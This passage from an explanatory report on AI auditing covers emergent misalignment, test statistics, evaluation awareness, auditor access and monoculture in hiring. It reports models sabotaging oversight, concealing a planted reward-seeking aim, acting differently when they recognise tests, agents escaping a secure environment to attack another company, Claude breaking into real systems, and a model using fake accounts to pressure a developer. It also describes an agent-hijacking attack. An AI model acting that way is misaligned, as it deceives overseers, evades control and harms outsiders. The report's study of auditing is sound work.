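At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues soon extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and got broad misalignment from all of them. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to notice in training data. Among models large enough to give coherent answers, the effect generally grew with size.

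More realistic training had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

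Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. Using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million components, they found one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, the model already contains something like a representation of a bad character, and training on bad data of any sort activates it.

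Nadaf tested a similar idea on a model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This is strong evidence for that model, but the block also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it is not a practical fix as it stands. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the original contrast, since the versions trained on "security course" code gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code.

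Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the data implies, or to the training process itself. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggest that it is also more fragile than the early papers implied. OpenAI had found that training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to zero. In the later experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign models almost at once, but the researchers found that the lengths of the training answers explained most of this. After they evened out the lengths, they could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

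Even rates of bad behaviour are hard to compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that these rates depend on which questions researchers ask, which model grades the answers and what cutoff it uses. They built a benchmark of 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour and compared models before and after fine-tuning, leaving out prompts on the subject of the training. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, some models with almost the same overall rate behaved badly in quite different ways. The paper also describes earlier work in which a supposed cure only hid the problem, so that models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

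Emergent misalignment is a good reason to test a model on unrelated topics after any fine-tuning. An auditor of a car-maintenance assistant, for example, would ask it about more than cars. This need not take many questions when the problem is common. If 6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions are misaligned, asking 50 of them would give the auditor about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

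### What a clean record proves

The same calculation in reverse shows how much an auditor can conclude from seeing no failures. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean samples, this gives the outcome assessor's bound of 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

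If people use a model 100 million times a day, a model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail as many as 30,000 times a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of use.

Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 questions may provide little more evidence than 50 tests. The bound also covers only uses that resemble the tests.

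In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast rare harmful answers in real use. A model that refuses a harmful request may still comply once in ten thousand attempts, and a simple pass doesn't record that probability. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability *p* of a harmful answer and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Statistical theory suggests that when there are many prompts, the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. So they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

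The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader set of trials, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt about a third of the time, while a simpler method did so 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin when one failure could be catastrophic, but a forecast with that margin is much more informative than a report that no failures were seen. The method has limits that matter here. The test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, and the researchers had specified the harmful answers in advance, such as instructions for making chlorine gas.

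### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model may fail a test because the testers used it badly. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got and what a skilled and determined user could get. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited them. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates models, that models often fail without tools or other support and succeed once testers provide them.

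Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of where the gap is largest. Models that had completed only their initial training scored close to the best versions later made from them by further training on tests of knowledge, but far below those versions in advanced mathematics and following instructions. An assessor who tests a model before further training may therefore learn a good deal about what it knows, but could seriously underestimate how well it will reason afterward.

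Elicitation can be as simple as letting the model try again. Suppose someone attempting the 20-step task can tell when a step has gone wrong and ask the model to retry it once, and that the attempts are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time then completes each step with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent.

| Chance of getting a step right | Completes 20 steps, one attempt at each | Completes 20 steps, one retry allowed at each |
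|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time looked nearly useless, but the same model finishes the task almost half the time if it can retry each failed step once. In practice the gain would be smaller because a model often repeats its mistakes, though a patient attacker can retry more than once.

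Developers say they try to elicit their models' capabilities properly, but it is harder to find evidence that they try as hard as an attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50 per cent on this point. The developer promised to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but did not show that this would match the efforts of the attackers it was worried about.

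Tests can also overstate a danger. A model that answers written questions about a pathogen may be of little help to someone working in a laboratory. Studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare and expensive. Most tests cover one AI tool at a time, although an attacker might combine several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the risk.

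### Models that recognize a test

Some models also react to signs that a prompt is part of a test. If this evaluation awareness changes how a model answers, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have observed it in openly available models, and cites reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for examples in commercial ones. Evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size.

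The same study examined six open models from four families. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so all six models carry some information about whether they are in a test. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model has no way of telling. This result alone is not especially alarming, since test prompts often look artificial and a model could register the difference without acting on it.

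A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could make even a large set of tests misleading. For example, a model might give a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 ordinary uses, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognized nine tests out of ten, only 1,000 of 10,000 tests could reveal the problem. The auditor would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and would in that case calculate an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true rate. If the model recognized none of the tests, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 20,000.

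More tests of the same kind would not solve this. Testers can make their prompts more realistic, for example by reusing real customers' requests, or they can look for internal warning signs. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect from the persona component that a training procedure was producing misalignment before it showed in the answers they sampled. Such a signal depends less on asking the right question, but someone must first discover what to look for.

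### The best case for testing

A defender of testing could accept all this and reply that testers need to find enough of the dangers early enough, not prove that a model is harmless, and that they can do better than running a fixed list of tests.

Auditors can hire people to search a model freely. This open-ended red-teaming is the only kind of test aimed directly at abilities nobody has listed, and each discovery can become a routine test for the next model. But nobody knows when to stop searching. A method ecologists use to count fish could help by estimating how many problems remain. Suppose two teams search the same model separately. One finds 20 problems and the other 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's problems, which suggests that it finds about half of what is there, so the total is probably around 30. Together the teams have found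 25, leaving about five. If only two problems had overlapped, the estimate would be 150, with well over a hundred still to find. The estimate is too low when some problems are hard for everyone to find, as strange abilities may well be, or when the teams share blind spots, as teams with similar training will. Even so, a small overlap is a clear warning that most of the problems have yet to be found.

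Testers could use forecasts from smaller models to decide when to search again. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can say in advance what those abilities are. So if a new model's loss is no lower than that of a thoroughly examined predecessor trained on the same data, big surprises are less likely. If its loss is much lower, the old results are little guide to what it can do, and testers should start a fresh search. This comparison fails once a developer changes the training data, as developers usually do between generations, and it doesn't cover abilities that later fine-tuning or new tools might add.

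For known dangers, a developer can set its threshold well below the point where harm becomes likely. Suppose it will not accept a 50 per cent chance of a user completing the 20-step attack. If the model gets one attempt at each step, it reaches that chance when it succeeds at about 97 per cent of steps. If the user can retry each failed step once, about 81 per cent is enough. A cautious developer would therefore stop at around 80 per cent, even though the model then completes the attack without retries only about once in 87 tries. Colleagues who want to release the model will think this much too strict, and they will have a point if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. The margin also has to allow for any further capabilities users learn to draw out of the model before the next test.

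A broad enough threshold can cover some unlisted dangers. A developer could reasonably set a limit on general skill at finding faults in industrial equipment, and the model might well have crossed it, even though nobody would have written a test for that particular way of wrecking transformers. To check such a limit properly, an outside auditor would have to score individual steps, fine-tune the model and perhaps examine its internal activity. An ordinary customer's account is unlikely to allow any of these.

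## How much access auditors get and what outside reviews have found

An auditor with an ordinary customer's account can type requests and read the answers. This is enough to catch a model that readily gives dangerous help, or a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, but it proves little else. If the auditor asks about attacks on transformers and gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the model lacks the information, withheld it, or had its answer blocked by a separate filter. The terms of service may also forbid the questions an auditor most needs to ask.

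In late 2025 most outside evaluators had roughly this much access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues with almost fifty contributors. Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that this was too little. They wanted auditors to have white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and internal activity (a narrower sense than NTIA's), and to see the developer's data, code, documentation and own test results. They argued mostly from methods, pointing out that researchers already had stronger attacks and better diagnostic tools that worked only with this access, so auditors without it had to use worse ones. The paper did not compare real audits done with and without such access.

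### What each kind of access adds

The first level of access above a customer's account is unrestricted querying. The auditor can query several versions of the model directly, with the safety filters off, and can read the model's written reasoning and the probability it gives to each token.

Token probabilities can help an auditor detect rare answers with far fewer queries. Suppose a model describes the attack on the transformers once in 10,000 requests and refuses the rest of the time. An auditor who only reads answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. With token probabilities, the auditor can write out the harmful answer and use a single query to get the model's probability of producing it. If the answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each a probability of 0.63, the whole answer has a probability of 0.63²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But the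 auditor has to know the answer already, and the model could word it in thousands of other ways.

An auditor who has the model's parameters can also fine-tune it. Training the refusals out of the grid model would show whether it is unable to describe the attack or was only refusing to. Auditors also need the parameters to check for the internal warning signs of emergent misalignment that OpenAI's researchers found. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said an assessor may need the parameters just to repeat someone else's test. Solaiman also said an assessor who tests only the model can miss what the software around it adds, since good software may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

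Training data is probably the most underrated item, at least for emergent capabilities, because it helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor who learned that the developer had trained its general assistant on utilities' accident reports might think of hiring a grid engineer. Querying the model would prompt that thought only if somebody happened to ask about electricity. But a frontier model's training text is too long for anyone to read, so the auditor must search it, and abilities can also arise from combinations of texts that each look harmless.

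Access to staff and internal records lets auditors learn what a company knows but hasn't published, and what it does with models it never sells. Oversight of those unsold models matters more than it used to. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a supposedly secure internal environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. Even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed this.

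An auditor's request for records can also lead a company to find problems it had overlooked. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit evaluator, before METR had read anything.

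Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts automatically, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An auditor would struggle to verify this by hand, since reading one flagged transcript a minute, day and night, would take more than 17 years. If the auditor checked a random sample of 3,000 flagged transcripts and found no mistakes, there could still be up to about 9,000 mistakes among all the flagged transcripts, by the rule of three. That check also would not cover the transcripts that the scan did not flag.

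### An experiment with a planted objective

Casper and his co-authors argued that deeper access should help. In 2025, Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams of researchers to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues wrote many fake documents describing about fifty invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on the documents and then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The model also went on to exploit the remaining flaws, which it had never been rewarded for doing. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from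 reward models, and not just a list of odd habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included searching the training data and using a tool to interpret the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

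This is a good demonstration that an audit can uncover an aim that a model conceals. It is much weaker as a comparison of levels of access, because only one team lacked the deeper access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without deeper access. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The experiment was also easier than a search for an emergent capability because the planted objective left direct evidence in the training data, which included documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. An emergent capability would not come with such documents, since no one intended it. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas an auditor of a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking for a problem that may not exist.

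### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would tell outsiders how much they can rely on an audit's result. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest, the auditor's conclusion should hold even if the company is trying hard to deceive.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What it could catch | What it could miss |
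|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Unrestricted queries to versions of one system; a few internal documents; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; some training data; safety cases; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
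| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the auditor's own monitoring; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

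They recommend the first level as a baseline for every frontier system, which they define as a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected the second level to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon, because much of the technology for proving how a company has used its computers does not exist yet. The fourth level borrows from arms control, and they suggest that the United States and China might eventually need it to verify an agreement on AI.

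Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, and the shortage of people who can do the audits seems a more serious obstacle.

The proposal's best argument may be for auditing whole companies instead of single models. A developer has many versions of its models at any time, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, so an accurate audit of one version can still give a wrong picture of the company. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm when software gives it the same task in small pieces.

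The levels help less with emergent capabilities than with dangers a developer knows about and hides, because Brundage and colleagues grade them mainly by how much the auditor must trust the company. An AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a company had run every test it claimed, yet the model might still have an ability that the developer didn't know about and none of the tests covered, such as planning an attack on the grid. Higher levels do help indirectly, because they give the auditor more time, the training data and the means to fine-tune the model. But Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the doubts that remain even at the third level. If every developer uses the same techniques, such a weakness would also be a correlated failure, and every company could still pass its audit.

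Brundage and colleagues' list of risks includes "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on chatbots, delusions that chatbots encourage, and self-harm. These are harms to individuals that can add up, and an auditor with a developer's records could plausibly measure them. But the list deliberately leaves out what they call structural risks: people losing skills because they delegate their thinking, upheaval in the economy, or a society so dependent on AI that a power cut does far more damage than before. They confine audits to harms directly traceable to something a company did or failed to do. Their framework isn't designed to audit structural risks, though they don't oppose such audits.

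They checked their list of categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. Every serious case involving a frontier system fitted one of the categories. This is limited evidence that the list is complete, because a slight political lean across fifty million conversations would never produce an entry.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

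METR has examined Anthropic's models and risk reports several times on different terms, and comparing these reviews gives a rough idea of how access affects them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

A review before a model's release can be much more limited. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it could query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the text, though METR approved the final version. METR called its assessment preliminary, which seems fair, because an outsider with two weeks can run a few tests and check whether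 the company's figures are consistent, but searching for abilities the company hasn't listed takes longer.

One outside review concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that harm from known misalignment is likely to stay small, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. An emergent risk would falsify the last of these claims.

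Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the company's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

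A conclusion that depends on limited capability is among the least durable an auditor can reach, because it stops holding when the models improve, possibly without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An emergent capability would therefore remove the main support for the low estimate. Safeguards would be a more reliable basis, since a good monitoring system might catch a model doing something nobody had predicted.

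After reading the unredacted version of Anthropic's report, Jurkovic and colleagues, who were outside experts, came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their view rested on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, so someone who read only that version could not have reached it.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On 15 October it announced that METR staff were working in its offices, on its equipment, with access like that of its own risk assessors. According to EconoTimes, six METR staff are working there. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact material in categories fixed in advance and decides what falls into them.

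METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest outside review of the series. It assesses a different risk, that of AI speeding up the development of AI. METR had access to the private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

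*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was strictly accurate, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two, and an outsider with access to the private version had to point this out.

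METR's reviews have also led Anthropic to make changes. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and then published an updated review that took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make. This is a respectable result for a voluntary arrangement. Critics such as Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reply that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that the two organizations are too close socially. Whether an auditor can be independent on such terms depends more on who appoints and pays it than on how much access it gets.

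METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which nothing had gone wrong. This complicates using audits to decide whether a model may be released, because some of the evidence that reassured the reviewers was available only after release.

METR also assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An assessor with access to four developers can notice a weakness they share, which an auditor inside only one of them could not. This could matter in cases like the Claude break-ins, where one outside partner had built all four of the faulty tests. If that partner had other customers, the same mistake could have occurred at each of them.

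### Government testers

Governments have resources that private auditors lack, such as classified knowledge about weapons and the people trying to build them. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both depend largely on developers' cooperation.

Their record so far suggests that they find real problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker. The centre's testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the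 computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This was an emergent risk in NIST's loose sense, because the danger came from the combination, and testers who examined each part separately might have missed it.

During one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Open-ended tests with realistic tools can therefore reveal behaviour that nobody thought to check for, but this one also exposed someone outside the test to that behaviour. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved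 better because of better training or because they had realized they were in a test. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour. Testers would have a better chance of settling it if they could examine the models' internal activity or suppress the part that registers a test.

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary period for the government to test American developers' models before release. A developer that expects bad results can decline, and one that takes part may allow only a short time to look for unexpected problems. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but, as Hiscott and colleagues report, decided not to publish it. Outsiders who hear that a model has passed therefore can't tell which tests it took or whether the framework covers more than well-known dangers.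 There are good reasons for secrecy, since a published list of dangerous tasks could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on known tests.

### What companies want to keep back

Developers give two main reasons for limiting access: security and commercial confidentiality. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without its safeguards, and every additional person with access is another possible source of a leak. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more access, acknowledge the danger and note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

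The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is similarly cautious in its report on third-party assessment. It treats outside assessment as a complement to developers' own testing, with protection for sensitive information. The Forum represents the companies that would have to give assessors access, so one would expect it to stress the drawbacks, but they are still real. A small non-profit with copies of five companies' models, for example, would be an obvious target for a hostile intelligence service.

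Security is a good reason not to send a model's parameters to an auditor's own computers, but a much weaker reason to stop the auditor from using them on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues suggested secure rooms and remote tools that let auditors run their analyses without holding a copy. METR's staff now work on Anthropic's equipment in its offices, which shows that at least one leading developer considers the risk manageable. Banks have long had resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic itself has made.

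Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an auditor may be allowed to see them but not to publish them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could give its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. This explanation is plausible, because if the risk is that AI development speeds up too much, describing what has sped it up at Anthropic might well add to the risk. But publishing the evidence would also help Anthropic's competitors, and an outsider can't tell which concern mattered more to the people who redacted it.

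METR partly addressed the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is far better than redaction without notice, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

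One remedy is for someone outside the company to read the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, unredacted reports go to an oversight body that could also inspect the audit itself. That body could judge whether each redaction protected a secret or only spared the company embarrassment. No such body oversees METR's work at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support evaluators who work inside developers, for example by helping to fund them, secure their access and protect their independence.

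## Harms that arise across many systems, and what impact assessments catch

Even an auditor with full access to one company's documents and models learns little about what happens at other companies. Suppose ten employers are hiring for similar jobs, and each one's screening software wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the ten systems err independently, the chance that all of them reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model and the applicant sends each of them the same résumé, the chance is one in five.

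An auditor at any one employer would get the same results in both cases. If a million qualified people apply to all ten employers, the total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, at two million. When the mistakes are independent, the average applicant gets two of these rejections, and almost nobody is rejected by all ten employers. But 200,000 people get ten rejections each if the employers share a model, while the other 800,000 get none.

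A similar result can occur even when employers use different models. Suppose ten employers each use their own model, and one qualified applicant in ten has an unusual career history. Each model rejects these applicants 90 per cent of the time. If it also rejects about 12 per cent of the other qualified applicants, its overall error rate is still 20 per cent. About 3.5 per cent of qualified applicants (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰), or one in 29, are then rejected by all ten employers, even though the errors of any two models have a correlation of only about 0.34 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

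### Why employers might all choose the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can hurt the employers as well. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

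If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to choose always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used an independent ranking, it would often still get its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to rank the remaining candidates again the next day than to appoint the runner-up from its first list.

They proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm will prefer to use regardless of what the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their human evaluators. An auditor who compared this algorithm with one firm's evaluators would correctly report that the algorithm was more accurate. That would encourage the firm to adopt it, even though both firms are worse off when both do so.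 The result doesn't apply to every algorithm, because both firms gain from using one that is accurate enough.

### Evidence from experiments and real hiring

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to measure the harm to individual applicants. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For the ten employers that use one model, the value is nearly two million.

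They then trained sets of models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. In some sets the models all learned from the same records, while in others they learned from separate records drawn from the same source. The error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often. The experiment closely resembles the example of the ten employers, and it confirms that an auditor who checks only accuracy can't tell the two situations apart. The overlap in failures was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule could miss it too.

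Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less consistent effects. The failures of image classifiers built on a shared foundation model overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch, so a regulator can't assume that products built on the same model will all fail in the same cases.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the effect in four years of records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants by how they play online games. The records covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any. The models turned down about 42 per cent of applications on average, and ten independent decisions at that rate would reject only about one person in 6,000 every time. People who apply ten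 times may choose harder positions, but the researchers still found clearly more people rejected every time than expected when they used each position's own rejection rate.

For comparison, they re-examined an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of those applicants who heard back from nobody was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job and the countries. The researchers also had no measure of applicants' quality, so some of the 4 per cent may have been poor candidates for all ten positions. But few of them can have been unsuitable for everything, because when pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful got 52 recommendations.

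The pymetrics records also show that auditing a vendor's results as a whole can miss discrimination. Across all positions, Black applicants' pass rate was 90 per cent of white applicants', which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but about 11 per cent of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants. An auditor therefore needs results for each position to find discrimination, and results from many employers to find applicants whom all of them reject.

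### How similar current models' mistakes are

Choosing a different supplier from its competitors may not protect an employer from these problems, because different suppliers' models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), an earlier study of systems already in use, reports that improving individual models mostly did not reduce the overlap in their failures.

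Other researchers have measured the overlap in different ways. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concerns panels of models that evaluate other models' work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three somewhat older models.

| Study | Comparison | Result | For reference |
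|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pairs among 71 models, on questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if they chose at random |
| Chen | 67 models on 330 mathematics problems | All wrong on 5.2% | 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine models on about 1,000 items | All wrong on 51 | Fewer than 1 if errors were independent |
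| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models' forecasts on 568 questions | Average error correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |

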